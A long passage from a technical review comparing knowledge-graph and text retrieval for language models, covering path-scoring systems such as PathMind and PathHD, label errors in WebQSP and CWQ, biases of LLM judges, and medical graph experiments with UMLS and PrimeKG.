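KG-IRAG clearly beat a single search, but it led KG-RAG by only three or four questions. It also beat GPT-4o when GPT-4o was given all the right data and didn't have to search (last row), so at least part of the benefit came from giving the model a few numbers at a time. A short database query could find these departure times exactly, so the test is weak evidence for any kind of language-model retrieval.

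KG-IRAG also tends to fetch one or two more steps of data than it needs. Yang and colleagues link this to hallucinations on questions with many numbers. In their manual check of 50 answers about earlier departures, 20% of KG-IRAG's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 14% of KG-RAG's.

### Scoring paths without a language model

Recent systems try to find good paths with cheap calculations and call the language model only at the end.

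#### PathMind's learned scores

PathMind first cuts out the part of the graph within three steps of the question's entities. A *graph neural network*, which updates each entity's vector using those of its neighbours, then scores every entity. In simplified form, the score is

s(e) = g(d(q, e) + f(e, a))

The term d(q, e) adds up the relevance of the paths from the question to entity e, f(e, a) estimates what remains between e and the answer, and g turns the result into a number from 0 to 1. The idea comes from A*, a route-planning algorithm that adds the distance travelled to an estimate of the distance left. The answer isn't known in advance, so PathMind estimates f from the question and the path so far. It keeps the three best entities in each round.

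PathMind's path finder is largely a trained answer predictor, because training raises the score of entities that are correct answers and lowers the score of all others.

Liu, Lin and colleagues also trained the language model, first to answer from paths and then to prefer the selected paths over others nearby. Removing this training lowered the WebQSP score by 22.7 points, while removing the ranking lowered it by only 5.5. On CWQ, a harder set built on WebQSP, the losses were 29.4 and 6.4 points. A team without thousands of training questions probably won't match PathMind's published scores.

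#### PathHD's vectors

PathHD, the system of Liu, Chung and colleagues, needs no trained path scorer. It gives each relation a fixed random vector made up of small matrices, and represents a path by multiplying its relations' matrices in order. Order matters because "founded by, CEO of" and "CEO of, founded by" are different paths. Suppose "founded by" is the matrix A and "CEO of" is B:

A = [0 1; 1 0]  B = [1 0; 0 −1]

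With semicolons separating the rows, AB = [0 −1; 1 0] and BA = [0 1; −1 0]. Their non-zero entries have opposite signs, so the cosine similarity of the two paths is −1. A method that ignored order would give both paths the same vector.

On WebQSP, the order-sensitive product scored 86.2% and the weakest order-insensitive one scored 83.9%. But Liu, Chung and colleagues suggest two ways to sample the matrices, and one of them uses diagonal matrices, whose product is the same in either order. A team that copies the method should sample them the other way, as products of random reflections.

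The system ranks paths by their similarity to a vector for the question's plan, then gives the top three to a language model in one call. Taking the top path without this call scored 85.4% on WebQSP and 70.8% on CWQ, and the call raised these scores only slightly, to 86.2% and 71.5%.

Calling the language model helps when a question has two conditions. One question asks for a film that Mary Jo Markey edited and Logan Lerman acted in. The top path led to films Markey had edited, and the path from actors to films ranked third but scored only 0.004 lower. The top path alone gave a wrong answer, but the language model combined both paths and correctly named *The Perks of Being a Wallflower*.

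#### A retriever trained on many graphs

A team in a specialised field would prefer a path finder that needs no training questions from that field. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) aim to provide one, GFM-Retriever, in *Retrieving Minimal and Sufficient Reasoning Subgraphs with Graph Foundation Models*. They first trained a graph network to fill in missing triples across 60 graphs containing more than 14 million triples in total, then trained it to retrieve.

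The system tries to select the smallest subgraph that still contains the answer. The ideal objective is to minimise

−I(a; S) + β · I(G; S)

S is the selected subgraph and I is *mutual information*, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The first term rewards a subgraph that is informative about the answer, and the second penalises one that copies too much of the whole graph. Since the system doesn't know the answer, Yuan and colleagues use the question instead. This is a compromise, because information about the question may not include the answer. In the left-turn corpus, for example, passage A contains a lot about the question but nothing about the treatment.

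The system then writes the best paths into the prompt, together with the documents that mention their entities. Yuan and colleagues tested it on three multi-hop benchmarks, using graphs extracted from text. With one search, it answered 55.4% of HotpotQA questions with exactly the reference wording, compared with 57.3% for HippoRAG2. It scored highest, at 60.5%, only when they combined it with a method that alternates reasoning and searching. More usefully for specialised fields, it retrieved documents better than three strong competing systems on seven other datasets, in fields including medicine and customer support, without any training on them.

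Their results can't show how much retrieval helped, though, because the row for GPT-4o-mini without retrieval has exactly the same numbers as the keyword search row in the retrieval results. This must be a copying error.

### Relevant facts against connected facts

A path is useful only if its links connect. Six, de Chalendar and Dufraisse (2026), in *The Structure-Content Trade-off in Knowledge Graph Retrieval*, studied the effect of splitting a question into simpler ones and retrieving facts for each. The left-turn question might become "What crashes happen on a flashing yellow arrow?" and "What treatment reduces left-turn crashes?" The search could find good facts for both but miss the fact that links them, which is that a left-turn-opposing crash is a type of left-turn crash.

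Six and colleagues scored each entity and relation by its similarity to both the original question Q and the current subquestion q:

score = (1 − α) · cos(z, Q) + α · cos(z, q)

Here z is the vector for the entity or relation. With α = 0 only the original question counts, and with α = 1 only the subquestion counts. The method extracts a connected piece of the graph for each subquestion, then merges the pieces.

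As α rose, the pieces contained the answer more often but were less likely to connect to each other. Accuracy was highest at α from about 0.3 to 0.7, where Llama 2 7B reached about 58% on CWQ and 78% on WebQSP. Over the whole range of α, accuracy varied by only about four points on CWQ and two on WebQSP.

With α = 1, the model answered 55% of questions correctly when the merged graph was connected and 48% when it wasn't. Some of that gap may come from the questions, because a simple question produces fewer pieces, which are more likely to overlap, and is also easier to answer. Six and colleagues note that poor subquestions could also cause some of the errors. When they checked 200 decompositions by their 32-billion-parameter model, they rated about one in five weak or poor.

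The models date from 2023, and a strong current model can probably join separate facts more easily, but it won't receive any link that the search left out. A safe default is to search with both the original question and the subquestions, as with rewritten queries in text retrieval, then check that the results connect.

### Scores on WebQSP and CWQ

WebQSP has 4,737 questions and CWQ has 34,689. About two-thirds of WebQSP questions need only one link, and none needs three. In CWQ, 59% need at least two links and 21% need three or more. The usual measure, Hits@1, is the share of questions for which the system's first answer is among the correct ones.

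These scores come from the tables of Liu, Lin and colleagues and Liu, Chung and colleagues, who copied many of the older scores from the original papers. GCR, from 2025, restricts the language model to writing paths that exist in the graph. GoG is another step-by-step system.

| System | Design | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no graph | Closed-book, PathMind's table | 61.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-4, no graph | Closed-book, PathHD's table | 73.2 | 55.6 |
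| RoG | Plan first | 85.7 | 62.6 |
| ToG | Step by step | 81.8–82.6 | 68.5 |
| GoG | Step by step | 84.4 | 75.2 |
| GCR | Path writing limited to the graph | 88.3 | 68.6 |
| PathMind | Learned scores | 89.5 | 70.7 |
| PathHD | Vector scores | 86.2 | 71.5 |

Since RoG, scores have improved slightly on WebQSP and more on CWQ, where the best-scoring system calls the model several times. No design scores best on both datasets. The systems also use different answering models, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence that one path finder is better than another.

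The two closed-book rows are harder to reconcile, because GPT-4o, the newer model, scores 11 points lower than GPT-4 on WebQSP and 17 points lower on CWQ. The prompts or the scoring must differ. The graph's benefit on CWQ is about 32 points over PathMind's baseline but about 16 over PathHD's. The newest closed-book models in either table date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

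#### Wrong labels

The WebQSP and CWQ question sets favour graph retrieval because their answers come from the graph, Freebase. WebQSP's questions came from web users, but annotators wrote a Freebase query for each. *GRASP* (2025) reports that, for CWQ, a program generated more complex queries from WebQSP's and annotators turned them into questions. Freebase closed in 2016, so answers marked correct can be out of date.

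Many were never correct. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 such sets by hand. They judged the answer correct for 52% of 100 WebQSP questions and 49.3% of 300 CWQ questions. With samples of that size, the margins of error are about 10 and 6 points. They found several kinds of fault:

- The question "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" has the answer 2005.
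- The answer to "Who is the president of Peru now?" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.
- For the name of the Australian dollar, the only accepted answer is "AUD", so strict matching marks "Australian dollar" as wrong.
- "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?" has no factual answer.

If about half the labels are wrong, a score near 90% measures how often a system agrees with Freebase, not how often it is right. A system that follows a path to Humala is marked correct, while a model that names Peru's current president from memory is marked wrong. The label errors therefore exaggerate the advantage of graph retrieval over closed-book answers, though they matter less when comparing two systems that read the same graph.

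Newer test sets deal with some of these problems. Zhang and colleagues built KGQAGen-10k, with 10,787 questions from Wikidata, a public graph that volunteers still update. A language model writes each question together with a formal query, and a program keeps the question only if running the query returns the expected answer. In a manual check of 300 questions, 96% were accurate. GPT-4.1 and recent graph systems did only moderately well on KGQAGen-10k. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) introduces GTSQA, which supplies the subgraph needed for each answer, so a team can score retrieval separately from the answer. Two people rated each question in an audit sample of GTSQA for clarity and for whether it matched its query.

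Checking the labels doesn't remove the graph's advantage. Like questions written from a team's documents, questions written from a graph can't measure coverage.

### When edges are missing

The best way to measure how much a system depends on a complete graph is to delete some edges and rerun the test. Liu, Lin and colleagues say real-world graphs are incomplete but tested PathMind on intact ones. Six and colleagues list incomplete graphs among the conditions their experiments don't cover.

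A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a random fifth of the triples is missing and each question has only one path to its answer. On WebQSP, 65.5% of questions need one link and 34.5% need two, so the share with an intact path is

0.655 × 0.8 + 0.345 × 0.8² = 0.745

If PathMind could answer only those questions, its score would fall from 89.5% to about 67%, not far above GPT-4o's 61.8% without a graph. On CWQ, it would fall from 70.7% to about 48%, below GPT-4's 55.6%. Extracted graphs can be missing more than the fifth assumed here.

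The real fall might be smaller because some questions have a second path and the model has memorised some answers. A deletion test can separate these two causes. For each test question, the team removes one triple from the path to the answer and reruns the system. If the system finds another valid path, the graph has useful redundancy. If it answers correctly without a valid path, it is relying on memory. If it answers wrongly when it should abstain, gaps in the graph could mislead an engineer.

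In one of PathMind's published failures, the question required a path from the politician Dennis Daugaard to South Dakota, where he had been governor. The search didn't return that path, and the model gave a wrong answer.

### Whether the cited path caused the answer

Supporters of graph retrieval say that a path explains an answer. PathHD prompts its language model for a short answer, the numbers identifying the paths that support it, and a rationale of one or two sentences. Liu, Chung and colleagues describe these rationales as faithful, but their main experiments measure only whether the answers are correct.

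The path a model cites may not contain all the reasoning behind its answer, as one of their own examples shows. The question asks for a film that features Taylor Swift and has music by John Debney. The model correctly answered *Valentine's Day* and cited the path from composers to films. That path can't support the answer by itself because it doesn't include Swift. The prompt also contained a path from actors to films, so the model may have combined the two and cited only one, or it may have remembered the film from training. An engineer who checked only the cited path would not have confirmed that Swift appears in the film.

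There is good evidence that paths affect answers in general. PathMind's score fell sharply with random paths, and PathHD's top path gave the right answer for most questions without any language model. But these averages over many questions don't show that a particular citation was the reason for a particular answer.

A team can test whether an answer depends on the cited path by changing the evidence. In the left-turn case, it could replace the CMF of 0.01 with 0.40 in the retrieved path. If the system still answers 0.01, the number came from the model's memory rather than the path. The team can also delete the cited path and keep the others. If the answer doesn't change, the cited path wasn't necessary, although another path may have supported the same answer.

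Changing a value in the graph tests whether the model follows the graph, but following it is desirable only if the graph is right. An engineer would want the model to question a CMF of 40 that should be 0.40. The system should therefore report any conflict between the model's knowledge and the graph, and show the source row for both the path and the value.

### Paths as training material

Paths can also supply exercises for training a model, which then answers without searching the graph. Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, did this in medicine. Their graph came from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which experts curate and which links diseases, drugs and symptoms. They made 24,000 exercises in five stages:

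1. Pick a starting entity, with a preference for those that the exercises have rarely used.
2. Walk along a random path without visiting any entity twice. The lengths vary, so that some exercises need one fact and others several.
3. Have Gemini 2.0 Flash turn the path into a multiple-choice question, usually a short patient case, that requires the whole path.
4. Have a reasoning model write out the steps to the answer, with the path as its guide.
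5. Have two other models check the steps and the answer, and discard failures.

In the first stage, an entity's weight is 1/(f + 1), where f is the number of times it has already appeared. An unused entity is therefore ten times as likely to be the next starting point as one that has appeared nine times. Without this rule, a few highly connected diseases would dominate the exercises.

In one path in the graph, diabetes predisposes people to kidney disease, which causes anaemia. A question based on this path could describe a tired patient with long-standing diabetes and ask for the likely cause of the patient's anaemia. The question doesn't mention kidney disease, so the model has to supply that link.

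Dedhia and colleagues tuned QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on these exercises and called the result QwQ-Med-3. They tested it on ICD-Bench, a set of questions they wrote for 15 categories of disease. QwQ-Med-3 beat both open and proprietary reasoning models in all 15 categories. Its lead was widest on the hardest questions, where exercises from longer paths helped most.

ICD-Bench favours QwQ-Med-3 because its questions come from the same graph as the model's training exercises. The paths in the test are new, but they can be made of links that QwQ-Med-3 has already practised and the other models have not. An error in the graph could also appear in both the exercises and the test, and a model that repeated it would be marked correct. ICD-Bench therefore shows that QwQ-Med-3 learned to combine the graph's facts, which is a narrower achievement than medical expertise.

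The results on outside medical exams are better evidence. QwQ-Med-3 did better on these exams than the model it started from, so some of what it learned carried over to questions other people had written.

A traffic safety team could generate exercises from a graph of the CMF Clearinghouse in the same way. The tuned model might learn to connect crash types with treatments, but the team would still need to retrieve the factors themselves when an engineer asks for them. The Clearinghouse keeps adding studies, and a tuned model can't show which row a number came from.

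## Comparing text and graph retrieval on the same questions

Path retrieval scores well on WebQSP and CWQ partly because the answers to those questions come from the graph. To choose between text and graphs, a team needs tests that run both kinds of retrieval on the same questions. Most such tests build the graph from the same documents that the text search uses, so they compare text with a graph extracted from it.

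### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two systems can score differently for reasons that have nothing to do with how they search. Five things need to match:

| Keep the same | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Text search looks better on a small, hand-picked pool of passages than on a full collection |
| Answering model | A stronger model makes up for a weak search from memory |
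| Number of retrieved tokens | A longer prompt is more likely to contain the answer, whichever method filled it |
| Reranking | One system gets a second chance to put the right passage first |
| Judge | A model acting as judge tends to prefer the longer answer and the one it reads first |

*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) measures the effect of corpus size by enlarging the pool of passages for 143 HotpotQA questions from 10 to 2,489. Dense retrieval found the right passage less often as the pool grew, so a test on the small pool overstates how well text retrieval works on a larger one.

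The questions also need to be ones that retrieval can help with. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered seven sets of open biomedical questions, scored by word overlap with a reference answer. It averaged 22.5 without documents and between 21.9 and 22.9 with each of three search collections. Question sets like these can't show which kind of retrieval is better, because adding documents or changing the collection barely affects the score.

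A trivial baseline is also worth adding. On PubMedQA, whose questions have the answer yes, no or maybe, *SelfGraphRAG* (2026) reports scores of 55.2% for a trained graph retriever, 51.6% for text retrieval and 25.6% for LightRAG, a popular graph method. The text system answered 92.39% of the "yes" questions correctly, which contributed 51.0 points to its score. The share of "yes" questions must therefore be 51.0/0.9239, or 55.2%, so a program that always answered yes would match the graph retriever's score.

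### General questions and news articles

Han and colleagues, whose study appeared at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2026, control most of these conditions. All their methods use chunks of about 256 tokens, the same embedding model, the ten top-ranked results and the same answering prompt. They used GPT-4o-mini to extract the graphs and Llama 3.1 8B to produce the main results. The methods retrieve different numbers of tokens, but the researchers match these numbers in a separate test.

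These are the F1 scores on two question sets. F1 here measures overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 100.

| Method | What enters the prompt | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | Ten chunks | 64.8 | 60.0 |
| Triples alone | Triples near the question's entities | 34.3 | 25.0 |
| Triples with source text | The triples and the chunks they came from | 50.3 | 42.6 |
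| Community summaries, local search | Entities, relations and summaries of small clusters | 63.0 | 61.7 |
| Community summaries, global search | Summaries of large clusters | 54.5 | 45.2 |
| RAPTOR | Chunks and summaries from a tree | 60.0 | 61.3 |
| HippoRAG2 | Original chunks, found through a graph | 61.0 | 63.0 |

Most questions in Natural Questions are about single facts. A chunk that resembles such a question usually contains the answer, so a graph adds little. Triples alone did badly because extraction and search each lost some answers, so the answer was usually missing from the prompt. Adding the source text recovered about half of the difference, but if a fact was never extracted as a triple, the search has no triple for that fact to lead it to the right chunk.

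HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article. On these, HippoRAG2, whose prompts also contain only original chunks, scored three points higher than text retrieval. The two methods that did best on HotpotQA were also within four points of text retrieval on Natural Questions, so a team loses little on single-fact questions by using either.

Some of these scores probably reflect what Llama learned in training. On Natural Questions, local search scored 63.0 even though its prompts contained the answer's exact wording for only 42.2% of questions. The summaries may also have stated some answers in other words. Han and colleagues report no closed-book run, which would have shown how many questions Llama could answer without retrieval. On HotpotQA, global search scored 15 points lower than text retrieval, although both methods' prompts contained the answer's wording for 88.6% of questions.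 This may be because a broad summary can include a name without the sentence that makes it the answer.

#### Questions about time and questions without an answer

MultiHop-RAG, the set of questions about news articles, separates four kinds of question. The figures are accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Inference | Comparison | Time | Unanswerable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | 92.2% | 57.6% | 30.7% | 96.0% | 67.0% |
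| Triples alone | 55.8% | 22.6% | 18.7% | 98.7% | 41.2% |
| Community summaries, local search | 86.9% | 60.6% | 50.6% | 80.1% | 69.0% |
| Community summaries, global search | 89.3% | 64.0% | 53.3% | 19.3% | 64.4% |
| RAPTOR | 91.9% | 55.3% | 45.3% | 90.0% | 68.8% |
| HippoRAG2 | 91.5% | 58.4% | 49.9% | 85.7% | 70.3% |

A model needs both events in its prompt to say which came first. Ten chunks that resemble the question may all describe the same event. Methods that follow links or read summaries also retrieve the other event, which probably explains the rise from 30.7% to about 50%.

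Much of that jump does not come from graphs, however. RAPTOR, which uses no triples, reached 45.3%. Prompt length matters even more. In the test that matches prompt lengths, with Llama 3.1 70B, the extra chunks raised text retrieval's accuracy on time questions from 25.7% to 43.7%, closing about three-quarters of the gap with local search, which scored 49.1%. On comparison questions, the remaining gap was 0.6 points.

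Global search scored only 19.3% on questions that the articles can't answer, against 96.0% for text retrieval. When a chunk lacks the answer, a model can usually detect that and report it. But a summary of a large cluster nearly always contains something on the topic, which the model turns into an answer. Triples alone scored highest on these questions, at 98.7%, probably because their prompts contained too little to support any answer, which is also why they failed on everything else.

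A system built on broad summaries would therefore be the worst choice for questions about treatments on FHWA's Most Wanted List, even though it did best on comparisons and time.

#### Longer documents

Graph retrieval's advantage on multi-hop questions does not carry over to every corpus. On NovelQA, a test about whole novels, HippoRAG2 answered 47.8% of the multi-hop questions correctly and text retrieval answered 47.3%. On single-fact questions, text retrieval led 68.7% to 66.3%. On LongBench-v2, HippoRAG2 led text retrieval 40.3% to 35.1% on questions that drew on several documents, but trailed it 33.8% to 37.5% on questions that drew on one.

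Reranking and repeated searching raised the scores of all the methods, but text retrieval still led on Natural Questions and graph methods still usually led on MultiHop-RAG.

The overall averages also don't show how often the methods disagree. On MultiHop-RAG, local search was right and text retrieval wrong on 13.6% of questions, and the reverse was true on 11.6%. These figures account for the two-point gap in the averages, and their size is the main argument for combining the methods.

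### Medical guidelines and old novels

Most benchmarks from before 2025 draw on Wikipedia or news, where facts connect only loosely. *When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GraphRAG-Bench to give graphs a better chance. Half of it uses treatment guidelines from the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which link symptoms, drugs and outcomes in a strict order. The other half uses novels from before the twentieth century, where the connections are looser and models are less likely to have learned the answers in training.

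The questions have four levels:

1. Fact retrieval, such as the region of France in which Mont St Michel lies.
2. Complex reasoning, such as how one character's agreement with another relates to views of England's rulers.
3. Summarising, such as the part that a boatman plays for visitors to the Cornish coast.
4. Creative generation, such as retelling a scene as a newspaper article.

GPT-4o-mini answered the questions using text retrieval or one of seven graph methods. The accuracy score combines similarity in meaning with agreement on facts. The last column shows how many of the seven graph methods beat text retrieval with a reranker.

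| Corpus and level | Text with reranker | HippoRAG2 | Best graph method | Graph methods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels, facts | 60.9 | 60.1 | 60.1 (HippoRAG2) | 0 of 7 |
| Novels, reasoning | 42.9 | 53.4 | 53.4 (HippoRAG2) | 5 of 7 |
| Novels, summarising | 51.3 | 64.1 | 64.4 (Microsoft's GraphRAG) | 4 of 7 |
| Novels, creative | 38.3 | 48.3 | 48.3 (HippoRAG2) | 5 of 7 |
| Guidelines, facts | 64.7 | 66.3 | 66.3 (HippoRAG2) | 1 of 7 |
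| Guidelines, reasoning | 58.6 | 62.0 | 62.0 (HippoRAG2) | 3 of 7 |
| Guidelines, summarising | 65.8 | 63.1 | 67.9 (Fast-GraphRAG) | 1 of 7 |
| Guidelines, creative | 60.6 | 68.1 | 68.1 (HippoRAG2) | 6 of 7 |

Graph methods did better than text retrieval on harder questions, especially for novels. On reasoning questions, the best graph method led by 10.5 points on novels but only 3.3 on guidelines, even though the guidelines have the clearer structure. The lead may be smaller on guidelines because text search found 86.5% of the evidence needed for reasoning questions there, compared with 64.5% in the novels. A guideline puts related facts near each other and repeats its key terms, which makes similarity search work well, while a novel scatters facts about a character over many chapters.

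The "best graph method" column makes graph retrieval look better than it would in practice, because it reports the highest score among seven methods. A team has to choose one method in advance, and a poor choice can score far below text retrieval. Microsoft's GraphRAG, which did best at summarising novels, scored 38.6 on medical facts, 26 points below text. On creative tasks about novels, reranking lowered text retrieval's score from 41.5 to 38.3, and only three graph methods scored above 41.5.

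Finding more evidence did not guarantee better answers. On reasoning questions about novels, the original HippoRAG found 87.9% of the evidence, more than any other method, but its accuracy was 38.5, lower than text retrieval's. HippoRAG2 found only 69.8% of the evidence but scored 53.4. Its prompts averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with 7,200 for the original, and their content was more relevant to the question. Text retrieval used about 880 tokens, so prompt length can't explain HippoRAG2's lead over text retrieval, although it explained most of the gain on time questions in the news articles.

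The way Xiang and colleagues wrote the questions may favour graph methods, though. They first turned each text into a structure of linked facts, then wrote the harder questions from chains of those facts. This gives an advantage to a graph method that extracts similar links. The questions planners or engineers ask in their own work may not follow such chains.

### More evidence, less relevance

In *LinearRAG*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval methods on GraphRAG-Bench's medical questions to find out why graph methods often do worse than plain text retrieval. Graph methods such as LightRAG and HippoRAG found moderately more of the needed evidence, but what they retrieved was less relevant, at 36.9% to 54.6% compared with 62.9% for text retrieval. For example, a weak link in the graph might bring in passages on economic policy for a question about the effects of climate change.

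They blame the extraction step, which can turn the sentence "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity" into a triple in which he did. Errors also build up across documents, because a program that reads one passage at a time doesn't check its triples against the other passages.

However, the relevance score may favour dense retrieval, because it measures how similar the retrieved material is to the question, and dense retrieval chooses its chunks by that same similarity. In the left-turn example, the note about lamps would score higher than the passage with the cure.

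The claim that graph retrieval finds more evidence also needs narrowing. Zhuang and colleagues report the same level-by-level figures for these methods as Xiang and colleagues. On medical reasoning questions, text retrieval found 85.0% of the evidence, HippoRAG 83.8% and LightRAG 82.9%. The clear gain was on creative tasks, where text retrieval found 44.9% and both graph methods found more than 81%.

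Accuracy is a better measure of how much the noise harms the answers. Zhuang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop sets, as well as the medical questions. Each method retrieved five items, and a model marked each answer right or wrong.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Musique | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 40.2% | 31.4% | 15.8% | 42.1% |
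| Text, five chunks | 58.6% | 43.0% | 29.6% | 61.7% |
| HippoRAG2 | 64.3% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 60.8% |
| LinearRAG | 66.5% | 63.7% | 37.0% | 63.7% |

Text retrieval beat all eight existing graph methods on the medical questions, but HippoRAG2 beat it by 5 to 12 points on the three multi-hop sets. Xiang and colleagues found HippoRAG2 ahead of text retrieval at three of the four levels of medical questions, so two teams using the same questions disagree about which is better. The gap between the methods is small enough that a different embedding model or chunk count could reverse it.

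Zhuang and colleagues designed LinearRAG, whose graph has no relations and links each entity to the sentences and passages that mention it. To find the nationality of the husband of Beatrice I, Countess of Burgundy, LinearRAG goes from Beatrice to a sentence that names Frederick Barbarossa, and from him to a sentence about his election as King of Germany. HippoRAG2 missed the link and answered "French". The language model reads the relations in the original sentences, so LinearRAG does not need to extract them. Its success is therefore evidence for following names from passage to passage, and some evidence against storing facts as extracted triples.

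### Summaries and biased judges

Some requests, such as summarising what one person argued in a meeting, have no short answer to check. Han and colleagues compared the methods on four sets of such requests, each with summaries written by people. They scored the methods' summaries with ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with the human one.

HippoRAG2 and text retrieval scored within 0.3 points of each other on all four sets. Global search scored far lower, with 3.2 against 6.3 for text retrieval on the meeting set QMSum and 5.5 against 9.8 on the story set ODSum-story. The requests concern particular people and events, and a summary of a large cluster leaves out the details that the human summaries contain.

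A second measure, BERTScore, compares meaning instead of exact words. On SQuALITY, a dataset about short stories, triples alone scored 83.2 and text scored 77.6, although the triples shared far fewer word pairs with the human summaries. Four of the eight methods scored between 77 and 78 and the other four between 83 and 85, so the gap seems more likely to come from how the team ran the scoring than from a real difference between the methods.

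#### Reversing the order

Edge and colleagues had found that global search beat text retrieval, but they used a different test. A language model compared two answers to a question about the whole corpus and judged which was better, without a human reference. Han and colleagues used the same kind of test on their own data, showing the model each pair of summaries in both orders. The table gives the share of QMSum comparisons that the graph method won.

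| Graph method | Criterion | Judge | One order | Reverse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local search | Comprehensiveness | GPT-4o | 97% | 12% | 54% |
| Local search | Comprehensiveness | GPT-5.4 | 44% | 12% | 28% |
| Global search | Comprehensiveness | GPT-4o | 59% | 0% | 29% |
| Global search | Comprehensiveness | GPT-5.4 | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Global search | Diversity | GPT-4o | 91% | 91% | 91% |
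| Global search | Diversity | GPT-5.4 | 59% | 56% | 57% |

In the first row, the same judge reading the same summaries strongly favoured the graph method in one order and text retrieval in the other. A study that used only one order could have reported either result. GPT-5.4's judgments varied less with order. When the two orders were averaged, both judges preferred text retrieval to global search on comprehensiveness. Global search won on diversity, which fits its design because diversity rewards a broad view of the corpus. This advantage probably explains part of the original result.

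#### An evaluation built to remove bias

In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) identify two further biases. Judges prefer longer answers. When two runs of the same system produced answers of about 200 tokens, a 25-token difference in length led to a gap of more than 50 points in win rate. Judges are also inconsistent. In five repeats of one comparison between text retrieval and FastGraphRAG, each method won twice and they tied once.

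Together, these effects can manufacture a result. The standard procedure gave LightRAG a 90% win rate against LightRAG.

Earlier studies also used poor questions, which a model wrote from the opening and closing parts of each document. One question about the first Harry Potter novel concerned predicting box-office success. Forty readers rated such questions 2.92 out of 5 for whether they were answerable from the book, against 4.40 for questions that Zeng, Luo and colleagues generated from an extracted graph and its source text.

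The new procedure judges each pair of answers in both orders, lengthens the shorter answer to match the longer one, allows ties and repeats the whole comparison 25 times. It was applied to 150 questions on each of three collections of university textbooks. On the agriculture collection, LightRAG's win rate against text retrieval fell from 66.7% in its developers' own study to 39.1% under the new procedure.

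Some of that fall happened simply because the old procedure had no ties. If a fifth of comparisons end in a tie, two equal methods will each win 40%. So 39.1% means LightRAG was roughly level with text retrieval on that collection, and over all the tests it was slightly behind. FastGraphRAG did best, but it led text retrieval by less than ten points.

The graph methods consistently gave broader answers, and their advantage over text retrieval grew as the collection size increased from 6 MB to 143 MB. Text retrieval was weakest on questions that span many linked entities.

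This evaluation has its own biases. The questions come from an extracted graph, which should help graph methods, and GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers. Text retrieval used about 4,200 prompt tokens per question, while FastGraphRAG used about 16,500. Han and colleagues closed most of the gap on time questions by adding chunks, so a longer text prompt might have removed FastGraphRAG's lead too.

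Some studies still report win rates without these safeguards. In *Integrated Multimodal AI System for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning, Object Sensing, and Damage Analysis* (2026), an engineering study, graph retrieval won about twice as often as vector search over the same chunks. This result is hard to use without knowing the order and length of the answers. Teams can avoid the problem by asking questions with checkable answers, such as a CMF and its crash type, and using judges only for the few questions without them.

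### Tests with curated graphs

The comparisons so far use extracted graphs, so they provide little evidence about curated graphs in specialised fields. The best evidence on those comes from medicine, where large curated graphs have existed for decades.

#### The medical concept graph

The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), from which Dedhia and colleagues took their training paths, combines 190 medical vocabularies and covers 3.49 million concepts. *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 studies that used UMLS to help models answer medical questions, typically with modest gains.

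Their own tests suggest that much of the graph never reached the models, because the systems often failed to link the questions to it. In QA-GNN, a well-known system, 58.8% of the answer options in MedQA, a multiple-choice set based on medical exams, matched no concept in the graph, so no path could lead to them from the question. QA-GNN and two other systems had also kept only two of the source vocabularies, which cut the number of concepts matched per question from about 68 to one.

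A looser matching tool, MetaMap, left only about 1% of answer options unmatched, but when the reviewers checked its matches by hand, only 35.6% were correct. Twenty-one of the 25 studies do not state which UMLS release they used. A modest gain under these conditions could mean that the graph is of little help or that the system barely used it.

#### A curated graph with newer models

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, connected models to PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes. In one condition, the system searched for entities similar to the question and added the triples around them. In the other, GPT-4.1 wrote database queries and corrected them when they failed, and it ended with a query that returned a result for about 82% of questions.

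| Model | MedQA, no graph | Nearby triples | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% |

None of these differences exceeds the margin of error, which is 4 to 7 points. Kim and colleagues similarly found that text retrieval did not help GPT-5.4 on medical exams. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that the models had already learned the facts in PrimeKG.

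The same graph method gave very different results on facts that no model could know. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru invented drugs, diseases and symptoms, put them in a graph and asked multiple-choice questions with four options. The graph raised accuracy from about 22% to between 98.7% and 100% for all four models.

One experiment asked 80 questions about 40 invented facts, supplying the facts either as short documents or as a graph built from them. Accuracy was 100% with both. The text condition put the right document straight into the prompt, so it didn't test the search. The result does show that, once the model has the fact, its form makes no difference to accuracy on simple questions. The graph's advantage was that a program could answer repeat questions about the same fact without calling a model.

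New facts can also be easier to guess than they seem. For 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, the models named the right drug for a condition about 84% of the time without help, because parts of a drug's name indicate its class. The exception was pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer. Its name does not indicate its use, and models without the graph were right in one of 12 attempts.

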